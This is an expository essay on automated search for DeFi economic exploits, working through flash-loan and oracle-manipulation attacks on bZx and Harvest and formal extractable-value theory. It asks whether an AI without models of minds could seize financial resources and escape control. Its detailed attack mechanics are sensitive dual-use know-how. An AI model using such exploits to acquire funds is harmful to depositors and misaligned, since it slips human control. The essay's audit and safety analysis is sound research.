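# Automated search for profitable DeFi attacks, and whether it needs a model of other minds

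## Economic exploits and what it means to find them without modeling minds

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is a set of financial services, mainly exchanges, lending and derivatives, that run as programs on a blockchain without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and the largest share of DeFi has run on Ethereum. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021), in a survey they later updated, put the assets in DeFi at about $700 million at the start of 2020 and more than $150 billion in April 2022. Theft grew too. In a separate survey, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) counted 181 incidents on two blockchains over the four years to April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion.

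Some of those thieves stole keys or exploited programming errors. Others made a series of trades and loans, each of which the programs accepted as valid, and profited at other users' expense. Researchers have since automated the search for such series, which raises the question of whether taking money this way requires any understanding of other people or only arithmetic.

### Contracts, pools, loans and oracles

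The programs in question are smart contracts, which sit on a blockchain, hold assets and run the same way for every caller. Anyone can call a contract or inspect its current state. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, describe users as active, because they start transactions, and contracts as passive, because they only react. The contract's state and the call fully determine that reaction. A bank clerk might grow suspicious of a strange request, but a contract will carry it out unless somebody wrote a check into its code to stop it.

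A user can combine several contract calls into an atomic transaction. Either all the calls take effect, with no other transactions running between them, or they all fail and the sender loses only the network's fee.

Most trading in DeFi takes place against a pool of tokens instead of a human counterparty. The commonest design is the constant-product pool, an automated exchange that sets its price by keeping the product of its two token reserves constant. If the reserves are x and y, a trader who puts in Δx of one token takes out Δy of the other so that

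x × y = (x + Δx) × (y − Δy).

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, give a small example of how a trade gets a worse price when it is large relative to the pool. A pool holds 10 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 10 WBTC (a token that stands for bitcoin), so its starting price is 1 ETH per WBTC. The product of the two amounts must stay at 100. If a buyer puts in 10 ETH, the pool holds 20 ETH and must end with 5 WBTC. The buyer receives the other 5, paying 2 ETH for each, double the starting price. A buyer with 0.1 ETH would have received about 0.099 WBTC, close to one for one.

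More importantly, the big trade leaves the pool with 20 ETH and 5 WBTC, so its price for the next small trade is 4 ETH per WBTC, even though bitcoin's price elsewhere hasn't changed. Ordinarily, arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, would sell WBTC into the pool until its price matched other markets again. The buyer can also reverse the trade by putting the 5 WBTC back into the pool and getting back the 10 ETH, less trading fees.

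Lending contracts have no legal recourse if a borrower vanishes, so they require collateral worth more than the loan, typically 125 to 150 percent of it at the time Qin and colleagues wrote. If the collateral later falls below a threshold, the contract offers it at a discount to anyone who will pay off the debt. Both rules depend on asset prices, which the contract reads from a source called a price oracle. Some lending contracts have used the current price in a pool as their oracle.

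A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same atomic transaction. Otherwise the whole transaction fails and the loan is undone. The lender therefore runs no risk of default and can lend to anybody. Aave, a large lending platform, charged 0.09 percent for flash loans in 2020 and had more than $1 billion available. A person with a few dollars for fees could therefore trade with a very large sum during a single transaction.

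Suppose a lending contract takes its WBTC price from the small pool and requires 150 percent collateral. A trader takes a flash loan of 10 ETH and buys the 5 WBTC, which moves the pool's price to 4. The trader then deposits the 5 WBTC as collateral, which the lending contract values at 20 ETH, and borrows 13.33 ETH against it. The trader repays the flash loan, keeps about 3.3 ETH and abandons the collateral. The lender's depositors are left with 5 WBTC, worth 5 ETH at the original price, against a debt of 13.33 ETH. Every contract ran as written. One of two attacks on the lending platform bZx in February 2020 worked roughly this way.

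### Exploits, bugs and stolen keys

An economic exploit is an attack that gains value by using calls the contracts permit to reach a state their designers did not foresee. In *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2021) note that the category is awkward because practitioners call these trades hacks even though the trader follows the contracts' rules. Often no single contract is faulty. In the example above, the pool works as intended and the lender's arithmetic is correct, but the connection between them creates the weakness.

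In an ordinary coding error, a contract fails to do what its author intended, such as when it pays out a withdrawal before updating the customer's balance. A stolen key involves no flaw in the contract. bZx also suffered this kind of loss. According to *A Survey of DeFi Security* (2022), an attacker sent malicious emails to its developers, obtained a management key and used it to upgrade a contract so that it would mint unlimited tokens.

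In practice the categories overlap. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues traced 42 percent of incidents to mistakes in contract code, 40 percent to protocol design (where they put market manipulation) and 30 percent to supporting services, including stolen keys. The figures add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several causes. The other bZx attack of February 2020, for example, involved both market manipulation and a bug. It distorted a market price, but Qin and colleagues found that bZx's code already contained a check that would have stopped the attack if the contract had invoked it properly.

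A search for profit also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate giveaway. A contract that lets anyone withdraw its whole balance might be either, and because the code could be identical, the search would flag both. A thief doesn't need to know which it is, but a defender who wants to sort real alarms from false ones does. Bartoletti and colleagues offer a partial way around this. They ask whether an attacker can cause a contract a bigger loss by using the rest of the blockchain than by dealing with that contract alone. The giveaway passes this test because it loses everything in either case. A contract fails if it takes bets on a token's price and settles them using the price in a pool that a large trader can move.

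Werner and colleagues use "economic" more narrowly. They call an exploit "technical" if the attacker can carry it out atomically, and "economic" if it takes time. On their usage, the 3.3 ETH theft would be technical. It would become economic if the lender averaged the pool's price over a period and the attacker had to hold the price up for that long. The broader definition covers both cases, but their distinction is still useful because other people get a chance to respond once an attack takes time. They also don't count some disasters as exploits. They considered the collapse of the Terra stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady price, closer to a run on a currency.

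### Systems that do not model minds

A mind-blind system models contract states and rules but not other agents' beliefs, goals or reactions. Its model can include the size of a stranger's debt, because that is a number in a contract's state, but not a guess about why the stranger borrowed or what she will do if the price drops. Such a system can work out the profit from the small theft above using only two reserves, a collateral ratio and a fee, without any information about the depositors who bear the loss.

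*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) argues against the assumption that reasoning about other people's mental states, which psychologists call theory of mind, can be cleanly separated from everything else a mind knows. Its example is a computer model of such reasoning in which no boundary marks "where the theory of mind ends and the theory of parking spots begins". If a search program has an explicit list of variables, someone can read the list to check whether any of them represent mental states. A large neural network trained on human writing has no such list, so anyone who claimed that it doesn't model minds would need evidence about what it had learned.

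AI safety researchers became interested in systems of this sort as a way to avoid the risks of an AI that models people in detail. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI that is prevented from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talk of inner mental life. An AI with a rich model of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. If its models of people were detailed enough, they might even be sentient, and the AI could wrong them simply by running them. An AI without such models might still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and therefore useful.

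Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), add an argument about checking an AI's work. If an advanced AI with no model of humans designs a city's transit system, and the design looks good to human reviewers, that is fair evidence that the design is good. The evidence is weaker if the AI does model humans, because it may have fitted the design to win the reviewers' approval. They also warn that a system with accurate models of people is only a short step from one that uses those models to manipulate people.

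Another proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect its internals to check that it was modeling nothing else. But such a model could not help make other AI systems safe for people, because that work involves thinking about people.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that this line of work was promising. He wrote that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and he doubted that the approach would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it.

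Recent papers contain newer forms of the idea. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only design engineering devices, including computer programs, and theories of how they work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering training data as an effective way to limit a model's knowledge of topics such as cyberattacks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the absence of theory of mind in a safety argument. Manipulating people requires understanding their beliefs, desires and emotions, so evidence that a model lacks that understanding is evidence that it cannot manipulate them well.

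That last argument is sound, but it covers only attacks on people. The *Singapore Consensus* lists persuasion and the autonomous earning or seizing of financial resources as separate capabilities that could help an AI escape human control. Keeping an AI ignorant of minds is meant to limit the first, and would limit the second only if taking money also required knowledge of minds. Smart contracts are the obvious place to look for exceptions, since they hold a great deal of money and have no minds. An AI confined to engineering would be well placed to understand them because they are computer programs. If it could find economic exploits, its ignorance of people would not protect the money, though whether it would have any reason to steal is a separate question about its goals.

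Auditors can defend a new contract by running the same search on it before anyone deposits money, then fixing the flaws they find. *Clockwork Finance* (2021), by Babel, Daian and colleagues, offers a framework that contract designers can use to test their own work and trading bots can use to look for profit. A mind-blind AI could therefore take over this part of defense, but persuading a protocol's managers to act on a warning would still require someone who understands them.

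### What the program has and what its designers gave it

A program that doesn't model anyone while it runs may still succeed because its designers understood other people very well. Run-time knowledge is what the search itself represents and uses, while design-time knowledge is what the designers built in beforehand, in the form of a rule, a shortcut or a choice of where to look.

DeFiPoser, the pair of tools that Zhou, Qin and colleagues built, depends heavily on the second kind. The team modeled 96 actions that a trader could take on DeFi platforms. For complicated trades, they wrote the platforms' rules as logical formulas, added heuristics to discard unpromising sequences of actions, and used a theorem prover to find the amounts. They also assumed that a trader could get ahead of others by paying a higher fee, because most miners (the operators who then assembled Ethereum's blocks) appeared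 to order transactions by fee. This assumption comes from observing how self-interested people behave, but the search treats it as fixed and does not model miners' motives.

*Clockwork Finance* criticizes some earlier tools for looking only for known attack strategies, and others for needing a hand-made list of possible actions. Its own search had no explicitly programmed attack strategies. This removes much of the reliance on human insight, but people still wrote the formal models of the four protocols it examined and decided what would count as a gain.

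Contracts contain some knowledge of people. When a lending contract offers collateral at a discount, the discount reflects its designer's belief that outsiders will do a task if it pays. Kumar and Garrabrant had already written that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. A search tool can use the discount without modeling why the designer offered it.

"No model of minds" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that nothing in the running search represents another agent. The stronger claim is that nobody used an understanding of other agents to build the tool, which is probably not true of any tool that people build for a financial system. The weaker claim is the one that matters for the safety proposals, though an AI working alone would lack some of what the tool's builders supplied. It could use the incentives written into a public contract, as any AI could, but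 it would have to do without a research team's private shortcuts or find its own.

### Finding, executing, keeping

An exploit has three stages, and a system that manages one of them without a model of minds may fail at another.

Finding the exploit means finding an action sequence, which is an ordered list of contract calls, and the amounts that make it profitable. Because the contracts' states are public, a searcher can test candidates on a forked chain, a private copy of the blockchain at a chosen block, without anyone else needing to take part or know.

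Executing an exploit depends more on other parties than finding one does, because the transactions have to take effect before the state they rely on changes. Werner and colleagues describe bots that scan pending transactions, copy any that would make money and try to get their own version in first. Defenders could also intervene in 103 of the attacks that Zhou, Xiong and colleagues studied, or 56 percent, because the attacker did not do everything in one atomic step. Few defenders used that window. Of 87 victims whose protocols had an emergency pause, 51 paused within 48 hours and only one within the first hour. An attacker in those years could often ignore the defenders, but only because they were slow, and a program that doesn't model other agents can't detect when they speed up.

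Whether an attacker keeps the proceeds also depends on other people. The ledger is public, so investigators can follow the money, and the exchanges where people turn tokens into ordinary currency may know who their customers are. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues found 33 attackers who had drawn their starting funds directly from exchange accounts, which could reveal their identities. Exchange staff, police and courts each decide how to respond. The search tools calculate profit as the value of the attacker's holdings after an action sequence minus their value before it, so the calculation leaves out anything these people do afterward.

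## The formal case: an exploit as a constrained optimization problem

Suppose a constant-product pool holds 100 ETH and 10,000 units of a token, so the token costs 0.01 ETH. A lending contract with 150 ETH to lend reads the token's price from this pool and lends up to two thirds of the value of any tokens a borrower deposits. An attacker spends p ETH on tokens in the pool, deposits them, borrows as much ETH as the rules allow and abandons the deposit. The attacker only has to choose p.

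Without trading fees the arithmetic is short. The purchase brings the pool to 100 + p ETH. The product of the two reserves has to stay at 1,000,000, so the attacker gets 10,000p/(100 + p) tokens, and the pool's price rises to (100 + p)²/1,000,000 ETH per token. Multiplying the number of tokens by the new price gives the value the lender puts on the deposit, p(100 + p)/100. The attacker borrows two thirds of that, having spent p, and makes a profit of

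p(100 + p)/150 − p = p(p − 50)/150.

The plan loses money if the attacker spends less than 50 ETH on the tokens and makes money if they spend more. A purchase of p ETH leaves the pool's price at 1 + p/100 times the average price the attacker paid. At p = 50, the lender values the tokens at 1.5 times their cost, so a loan of two thirds of that value equals what the attacker spent, and the lending limit no longer protects the lender.

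Past that point the formula's value grows without limit, but the lender has only 150 ETH to lend. The loan reaches 150 ETH when p is about 108.1, which gives a profit of about 41.9 ETH. Spending more on tokens doesn't increase the loan, so the extra spending is subtracted from the profit.

Profit first falls as p grows, reaching a loss of about 4.2 ETH at p = 25, and then rises. A simple search program that started with a small purchase and kept only changes that improved the result would therefore end up buying nothing.

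Even with the best p, the attacker misses some of the available profit. The lender has paid out 150 ETH and holds about 5,195 tokens, worth 52 ETH at the old price, so its depositors have lost 98 ETH, more than twice what the attacker gained. The other 56 ETH is in the pool, where the token is now overpriced. If tokens are still on sale elsewhere for 0.01 ETH, the first trader to buy some and sell them into the pool will collect it. The attacker could have added that trade to the plan, but could not have found it by varying p.

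### Steps, constraints and an objective

Qin and colleagues put problems of this kind into a general form. Each thing a platform lets a user do, such as swapping or borrowing, becomes a state transition function,

S′ = T(S; p),

where S is the state before the step, p is the amount the attacker chooses and S′ is the state afterward. The state includes the attacker's balances and whatever internal figures of the platform matter. Each step also has constraints, C(S; p). Some come from Ethereum, which doesn't allow a negative balance. Others come from the platform, such as the repayment rule for flash loans.

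An attack with N steps is a nest of these functions, in which each step starts from the state the previous one produced:

S_N = T_N(… T₂(T₁(S₀; p₁); p₂) …; p_N).

The starting state S₀ is public, so the final state depends only on the amounts. The attacker's problem is then to

maximize O(S₀, S_N) over p₁, …, p_N, subject to the constraints of every step,

where the objective O is usually the increase in the attacker's balance. In the toy example the steps are a flash loan, a swap, a collateralized loan and a repayment. They share one free amount, and the lender's 150 ETH is the constraint that stops it from growing.

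Optimization routines for such problems are standard software. Qin and colleagues used one from SciPy, a free library for scientific computing. The routine improves a starting guess step by step, so it can in principle get stuck as the small purchase did.

A person still has to supply the steps in order, and the optimizer finds only the amounts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that discovering new attacks this way might mean trying every combination of steps, a number that grows very quickly, and that someone has to write a formula for each step by hand. Zhou and colleagues added a search over sequences to much the same formulation, and later tools such as FlashSyn also search for both the sequence and the amounts.

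### The bZx attacks, replayed

The two bZx attacks of February 2020 gave Qin and colleagues real plans to optimize.

On 15 February an attacker took a flash loan of 10,000 ETH. The attacker deposited 5,500 ETH with Compound, another lending platform, and borrowed 112 WBTC against it. The attacker put another 1,300 ETH into a leveraged bet at bZx that ETH would fall against WBTC. To open that position, bZx swapped 5,637.62 ETH, most of it belonging to its lenders, in a pool on the exchange Uniswap that held only 77 WBTC. bZx received 51.35 WBTC at 109.79 ETH each, three times the pool's starting price of 36.55. The attacker then sold the 112 WBTC from Compound into this inflated pool for 6,871.41 ETH and repaid the flash loan.

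That left the attacker with 71.41 ETH and a debt of 112 WBTC to Compound. Over the next two days the attacker bought 112 WBTC for 4,377.72 ETH, paid off the debt and recovered the 5,500 ETH deposit, for a total gain of 1,193.69 ETH. As in the toy example, the victims lost much more than the attacker gained. bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ETH, and the attack pushed Uniswap's price so far from the market price that another trader could make 26.89 WBTC, roughly 1,050 ETH, by correcting it.

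The attack of 18 February fitted into a single transaction and resembled the toy example more closely. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of it on sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, on the two exchanges that bZx used as its price oracle. This raised the price of sUSD on those exchanges to about two and a half times its normal level. The attacker then bought far more sUSD, for 3,517.86 ETH, on a market called Synthetix where the price hadn't moved, and used all the sUSD as collateral to borrow 6,799.27 ETH from bZx. Buying most of the sUSD at the normal price improves on the toy plan, in which the attacker pays the inflated price for every token.

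The table compares the attackers' results with the optimized ones. The amounts for 15 February are the deposit at Compound and the stake in the leveraged bet. For 18 February they are the purchases on Uniswap, on the exchange Kyber and on Synthetix.

| | 15 February | 18 February |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts the attacker used (ETH) | 5,500; 1,300 | 540; 360; 3,517.86 |
| Attacker's profit (ETH) | 1,193.69 | 2,381.41 |
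| Optimal amounts in the model (ETH) | 2,470.08; 1,456.23 | 898.58; 546.80; 3,517.86 |
| Optimal profit in the model (ETH) | 2,778.94 | 6,323.93 |
| Average solving time | 6.1 milliseconds | 12.9 milliseconds |
| Best profit on a forked chain within the limits of the time (ETH) | 1,958.01, atomic part only | 4,167.01 |

The attacker of 15 February borrowed and sold too much WBTC. By the end of the sale, the pool was paying only 11.50 ETH for the next WBTC, while replacing one later cost 39.08 ETH. In the optimal plan, the attacker borrows about 51 WBTC instead of 112 and stops selling when the pool's price falls to 39.08 ETH. On 18 February, the attacker spent too little on moving the oracle but had already bought all the sUSD that Synthetix could supply, so the third amount stays the same.

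Qin and colleagues then tried the optimized amounts on forked chains, each starting one block before the attack. The optimum for 15 February didn't work, because the formulas only approximate the contracts. By trial and error, they found that the leveraged bet could be no larger than 1,344 ETH. They added that limit as a constraint and solved the problem again. The new amounts earned 1,958.01 ETH within the atomic transaction, compared with the real attacker's 71.41 ETH. Qin and colleagues did not replay the repayment of the Compound loan, which would have added about 470 ETH by the model's figures.

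The optimum for the 18 February attack did run and earned 6,262.28 ETH, but it needed more computation than an Ethereum block could hold at the time. A version that fitted within a block earned 4,167.01 ETH, or 1.75 times the attacker's profit, whereas the unrestricted model's estimate was 2.7 times.

The people who came up with these plans collected only around half of what the same plans could have earned, because they chose the amounts badly. Choosing the amounts was the easy part for a machine, but the experiment doesn't test whether a machine could have come up with the plans.

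### No one can react inside a transaction

Manipulating an ordinary market involves guessing what other people will do. Someone who drives up the price of a thinly traded share needs others to buy near the top, and will be stuck with the shares if they don't. An atomic transaction removes this problem. Qin and colleagues compare it to locking every market involved and releasing the lock after the last step. The attacker interacts only with contracts, and until the lock is released, nobody else can trade against the distorted price, withdraw a deposit or pause a contract.

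The main reason to think an exploit can be pure arithmetic is that, if the whole attack is atomic and the starting state is known, no one else can make a move that changes the result. In the toy example, understanding other people better would not change the 108.1 ETH that the attacker spends.

Atomicity also makes mistakes about the state cheap, because an attacker can attach a condition that the transaction fail unless it ends in profit.

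But the lock covers only the transaction itself, which produced 71.41 ETH, or 6 percent of the profit from the 15 February attack. The rest depended on the price of WBTC over the next two days, while the attacker bought it back in small amounts to avoid driving the price up. If the price had risen by about a quarter, from the 39.08 ETH the attacker paid to 49.10 ETH, buying the WBTC back would have cost as much as the deposit was worth. The attacker could then have abandoned the deposit and kept the 71.41 ETH. That option limited the risk, but the other 94 percent of the profit still depended on what other traders did.

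The optimization avoided this uncertainty by using hindsight. Its "market price" for WBTC, 39.08 ETH, is the average price the attacker later paid. A program running on 15 February would have had to forecast that price, and the forecast would have affected its answer, because the optimal plan sells WBTC until the pool's price matches the cost of buying it back. The pool's price before the attack, 36.55 ETH, would have worked well as a forecast here, but a similar guess might not have in a less stable market.

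A program can forecast prices by extrapolating from past ones, without representing anyone's beliefs or goals, so a system with no model of other minds could have carried out both parts of the attack. It would have faced the same market risk as anyone else, and it would have struggled to foresee a deliberate response, such as a rival buying up WBTC because the attacker was known to need it. It could also have reduced its exposure, since about four fifths of the expected profit in the plan that ran on the forked chain arrives within the transaction.

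Qin and colleagues tried to measure the value of atomicity for ordinary arbitrage, in which a trader buys on one exchange and sells on another. They took 6.4 million real Ethereum transactions and replayed up to 5,000 of them between the purchase and the sale, correcting for the general movement of the asset's price. With 5,000 transactions, the average profit fell by $123.49 (±$1,375.32) in a market between ETH and the dollar-pegged token DAI, and by $1.77 (±$10.59) in one between ETH and the token MKR. The ranges are much larger than the averages, so the averages are weak evidence that delay reduces profit.

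The simulation also leaves out the main danger, because the people who sent those transactions had never seen the simulated purchase. On a live market, a rival who saw the purchase could make the matching sale first.

### Proving that nobody can do better

An optimized plan shows that an attacker could take at least a certain amount. Someone defending a contract needs a guarantee that no plan can take more than a set limit. Researchers express this guarantee in terms of extractable value, the most an actor can gain from a given state by choosing, inserting and ordering transactions.

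In *Clockwork Finance*, Babel and colleagues define it for a player P, a state s and a set 𝓑 of block sequences that P could bring about:

EV(P, 𝓑, s) = the maximum, over all sequences in 𝓑, of P's final balance minus P's starting balance.

Balances are measured in the blockchain's main currency. The most important case is a miner, who can put users' pending transactions in any order, leave some out and add others. A miner can do everything an ordinary user can, so any upper limit on a miner's gain also applies to ordinary users.

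The same quantity gives them a test of whether contracts are safe together. Let s′ be the state after someone adds a new contract. The new contract is ε-composable if

EV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) × EV(P, s),

where both sides refer to a miner's extractable value. In other words, the newcomer must not raise the total that a miner could extract by more than a small fraction. One of their examples is a contract that holds 100 ETH and accepts a 100 ETH bet on a token's price, which it reads from a pool. A miner can place the bet, put all the pending trades that raise the price first, claim the winnings and then let the remaining trades through. Other users' trades move the price, so the miner needs no money for that.

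*DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023) objects that this test uses the extractable value of the whole blockchain as its baseline, so a contract designed to pay out money fails even if it affects nothing else. Bartoletti and colleagues propose a test that avoids this by measuring only losses to particular contracts. Under their test, though, removing contracts from the surroundings can, surprisingly, destroy the safety property, just as adding them can.

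Babel and colleagues also built a tool that takes models of the contracts, a starting state, a set of transactions, and the claim that extractable value is no greater than zero. It either proves the claim or produces a sequence of transactions that refutes it, with a formula for the profit. In one historical case, a trader had earned 76 ETH from arbitrage between two exchanges, and the tool found a profit of 123 ETH.

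These proofs cover only attacks in which the miner's additional transactions follow templates that the user supplies, so an attack outside the templates could exceed the bound. The number of possible orderings also grows factorially, so the team could search every ordering only in blocks with nine or fewer relevant exchange transactions, and sampled 400,000 orderings in larger blocks.

Their headline estimate of $56 million a month comes from sampled blocks in 2021. It measures the gap between the best and worst transaction orderings for a user working with the miner, so it isn't an estimate of theft.

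Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2025), in *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean*, offer a way to prove a bound over infinitely many strategies. The defender assigns each state σ a number, which is a guess at how much an attacker could still extract from it. The defender must show that some sequence really does earn the guess for the starting state, and that every possible move satisfies

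gain(σ₀ → σ₁) + guess(σ₁) ≤ guess(σ₀).

A move can therefore never earn more than the amount by which it lowers the guess. Adding up this inequality over any sequence of moves shows that the total gain can't exceed the initial guess. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

With this method they proved that a sandwich attack is the best possible strategy against a simplified constant-product pool with one pending trade. In a sandwich attack, the attacker trades just before another user and reverses the trade just afterward. Suppose a pool holds 6 units each of two tokens worth 4 and 9 on other markets. A user's pending order offers 3 units of the cheaper token for at least 1 unit of the other, though the pool would currently give 2. The attacker makes the same purchase first, lets the user's order go through for 1 unit and trades back, gaining 9. Without the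 user's order, the attacker could gain at most 6.

This user had to write the least they would accept into the order, whereas a negotiator has to find out or guess the other side's minimum. A pending transaction is a signed record of what its sender has agreed to do, so extractable-value models can take account of some intentions without modeling any minds. But they can't determine from that record what the sender would do next.

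### Players who don't respond

Babel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a transaction would earn a miner 1 ETH now, or 10 ETH if another player first changed a contract's state. Their definition counts the 1 ETH. Deciding whether to wait would require knowing the probability of the other player's move, and finding the best plan over all future states would require perfect knowledge of everyone's strategy. They consider that unrealistic and analyze only the current state.

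In one experiment, they modeled a vote that a contract decides by counting the tokens staked on each side at a certain block, and a bet that pays if the vote passes. The tool found that an attacker could win whenever x > z − y, where x is the amount available in flash loans, y is the stake in favor and z is the stake against. That is enough to show the voting rule is unsafe. But the model represents the opposing voters only as the number z, so it leaves out the possibility that they notice the attack and add to their stake.

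*A theoretical basis for MEV* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2023) extends the theory to cover what an attacker can learn from pending transactions. Suppose a contract pays a deposit to whoever reveals a secret, and the rightful owner submits a transaction containing it. An attacker can copy the secret into a new transaction and claim the deposit first. A model would miss this attack if it only let attackers reorder other people's transactions or write their own without reading the pending ones. Bartoletti and Zunino therefore let an attacker use any transaction that can be constructed from the attacker's private keys and the contents of pending transactions. The extractable value, MEV_A(S, X), is the most that a group of actors A can gain from any sequence of such transactions, given a state S and pending transactions X.

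They also needed a definition of an outsider. A customer who withdraws savings from a bank contract gains tokens, but isn't attacking it. Their solution is

MEV(S, X) = min over B of the max over A ⊆ B and S′ ≈ S of MEV_A(S′, X).

Here B can be any set that includes all but finitely many possible actors, and S′ ≈ S means that the tokens in users' wallets may change hands before the attack. The minimum removes anyone with special rights, such as the bank's customers. The maximum then gives the remaining actors whatever capital they need. Using this definition, Bartoletti and Zunino proved that the bank contract and a crowdfunding contract offer outsiders nothing. Constant-product pools and lending pools do offer outsiders something to extract.

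They describe the formula as game-theoretic, with honest players choosing B to limit the damage and attackers choosing A to increase it. The game involves very little strategy, because the honest players can only rule out some identities, hold no beliefs, and do not respond to an attack.

Bartoletti and Zunino accept that a theory of attacks lasting several blocks would have to include the strategies of honest users, because assuming that everyone is willing to do anything would greatly overstate the danger. Taking the attacker's best outcome over all possible futures wouldn't help either. In a game where the attacker has to guess whether a secret number is odd or even, that would amount to giving the attacker the secret.

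### Profit as a specification

Formal verification usually starts with a written specification of what a program should do. For a bank contract, it might state that only a depositor can withdraw a deposit. Either someone who knows the contract's purpose writes the rules, or a tool generates them. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) uses generated rules and reports 13 contracts with exploitable bugs, 10 of which other automated tools had missed.

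"No outsider can profit" is also a specification, and using it doesn't require anyone to explain the contract's purpose. It applies equally to a bank, an exchange or a combination of contracts written independently. A search for profit can therefore find flaws that no one thought to write a rule against.

A profit function includes almost nothing about incentives. It represents one actor, who prefers more to less, and a list of prices. It doesn't represent what the contract's designer or anyone else wants. If an attacker mainly wants to destroy a competitor, or stands to gain from a bet outside the model, the function gives the wrong score. For this reason, Babel and colleagues exclude attacks without financial gain from their definition. Incentives can enter the calculation if someone writes them into a contract. For example, Babel and colleagues discuss a contract through which a user bribes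 a miner to choose a favorable order of transactions.

Bartoletti and Zunino tried to separate attacks from legitimate gains without asking about anyone's purpose. They define "bad" extractable value as

MEV(S, X) − MEV(S, ∅),

the part that an attacker can get only by using other people's pending transactions. This counts sandwich attacks as bad and ordinary arbitrage as acceptable, which agrees with most opinion in the field. But a contract that takes bets on a manipulable pool price has no "bad" extractable value by this definition, because the attacker needs nobody's pending transaction. The theft in the toy example would pass for the same reason. Bartoletti and Zunino acknowledge that the definition also misses the 2016 theft from the DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, which exploited a coding bug.

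Nexus Mutual insured bZx's users against failures of the code to work as intended, but not against poor design. After the 15 February attack, it had to decide which of the two had occurred, though the attacker's profit was the same either way. According to *Clockwork Finance*, the fund paid after some debate, because it judged that bZx's developers had meant the code to block such a trade.

### Known state, fixed prices, one actor

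Treating an exploit as an optimization problem requires knowing the state in which the transactions will run. Qin and colleagues knew this state because they started their forked chains from the block before each attack. An attacker working live has to submit a transaction and hope that the relevant balances don't change before it runs. In theories of extractable value, the attacker has more power. Bartoletti and Zunino assume that attackers can see pending transactions and choose their order, and their axioms exclude the private channels through which some users send transactions to selected block builders.

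Prices also have to stay fixed. Bartoletti and Zunino value a wallet by multiplying the amount of each token by its price, and they justify this by considering only a single block. The price in their formula doesn't fall when the attacker sells. This doesn't affect the toy example, which ends with ETH, but the formula could overvalue a million units of a little-traded token, which the attacker might have trouble selling. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by maximizing the trader's balance of one chosen asset and requiring all other balances to end where they began.

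The optimization has only one actor. Qin and colleagues assume a single rational attacker, and Bartoletti and Zunino treat a group of attackers as having one combined wallet, so if members can gain only at each other's expense, the group's extractable value is zero. Real searchers don't pool their wallets, and several may find the same opportunity at once. This doesn't matter for Babel and colleagues, because the miner who orders the transactions can always take the opportunity from whoever found it. That is enough to calculate how much a contract could lose, but how much a particular searcher would keep depends on what rivals are willing to pay the miner.

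## Experiments on past attacks: tools that synthesize the sequence and its amounts

Qin and colleagues took the sequences of actions from two real attacks and improved the amounts. An attack synthesizer constructs the sequence as well as solving for the amounts that maximize profit. Researchers mostly test such tools on past thefts. They fork the chain one block before the theft, run the tool, execute the best attack it finds on the fork, and compare the profit with what the real attacker made.

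Running a plan on the fork shows whether it makes money, so nobody has to argue about whether a reported flaw is real. But the researchers choose the block and the victim knowing that an attack exists, and they often know every step of it. The meaning of a tool's score depends heavily on how much of that knowledge they give the tool.

### The Harvest attack

*FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2024) explains its tool using a theft from Harvest Finance on 26 October 2020. Harvest ran vaults, contracts that pool customers' deposits and invest them in other protocols. A customer who deposited USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, received shares called fUSDC and could later exchange them back for USDC. Harvest valued the shares using the balances of a pool on Curve, an exchange for tokens that should have about the same price. Selling a lot of USDT, another dollar token, into that pool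 lowered Harvest's estimate of the value of its investments, so the next depositor got more shares for the same money.

The attacker took flash loans of 18.3 million USDT and 50 million USDC, and then made four calls:

1. Swap 17,222,012 USDT for 17,216,703 USDC in the Curve pool, which lowered Harvest's valuation.
2. Deposit 49,977,468 USDC in the vault and receive 51,456,280 fUSDC.
3. Swap 17,239,234 USDC back into 17,230,747 USDT, which returned the valuation to normal.
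4. Exchange the fUSDC for 50,298,684 USDC.

The vault paid out 321,216 USDC more than it took in. The two swaps cost the attacker a net $13,796, leaving a profit of $307,420. That is less than half a percent of the borrowed money, but the attacker ran the same steps against this vault 17 times and also attacked Harvest's USDT vault. Harvest Finance's *fUSDC/fUSDT Economic Attack Oct 26 2020* gives the total loss as $24 million. The Block's *DeFi protocol Harvest Finance exploited, attacker drained $33.8M and then returned $2.5M* gives the higher figure, which Chen and colleagues also use.

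### Why exact formulas failed

To find such an attack automatically, a tool has to predict what each call will do. One established method is symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of its inputs and builds formulas for the result. A solver then looks for inputs that satisfy the formulas.

The Curve pool defeats this method. If the pool holds n kinds of token with balances xᵢ, it maintains

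A·nⁿ·Σxᵢ + D = A·nⁿ·D + Dⁿ⁺¹ / (nⁿ·∏xᵢ),

where A is a constant and D is the total number of tokens the pool would hold if they all had equal prices. This pool had four kinds of token, so finding D means solving an equation of the fifth degree, for which there is no closed-form solution. The contract starts from a guess and improves it in a loop of up to 255 rounds. Each round uses the result of the previous one, so the symbolic formula soon becomes unmanageable.

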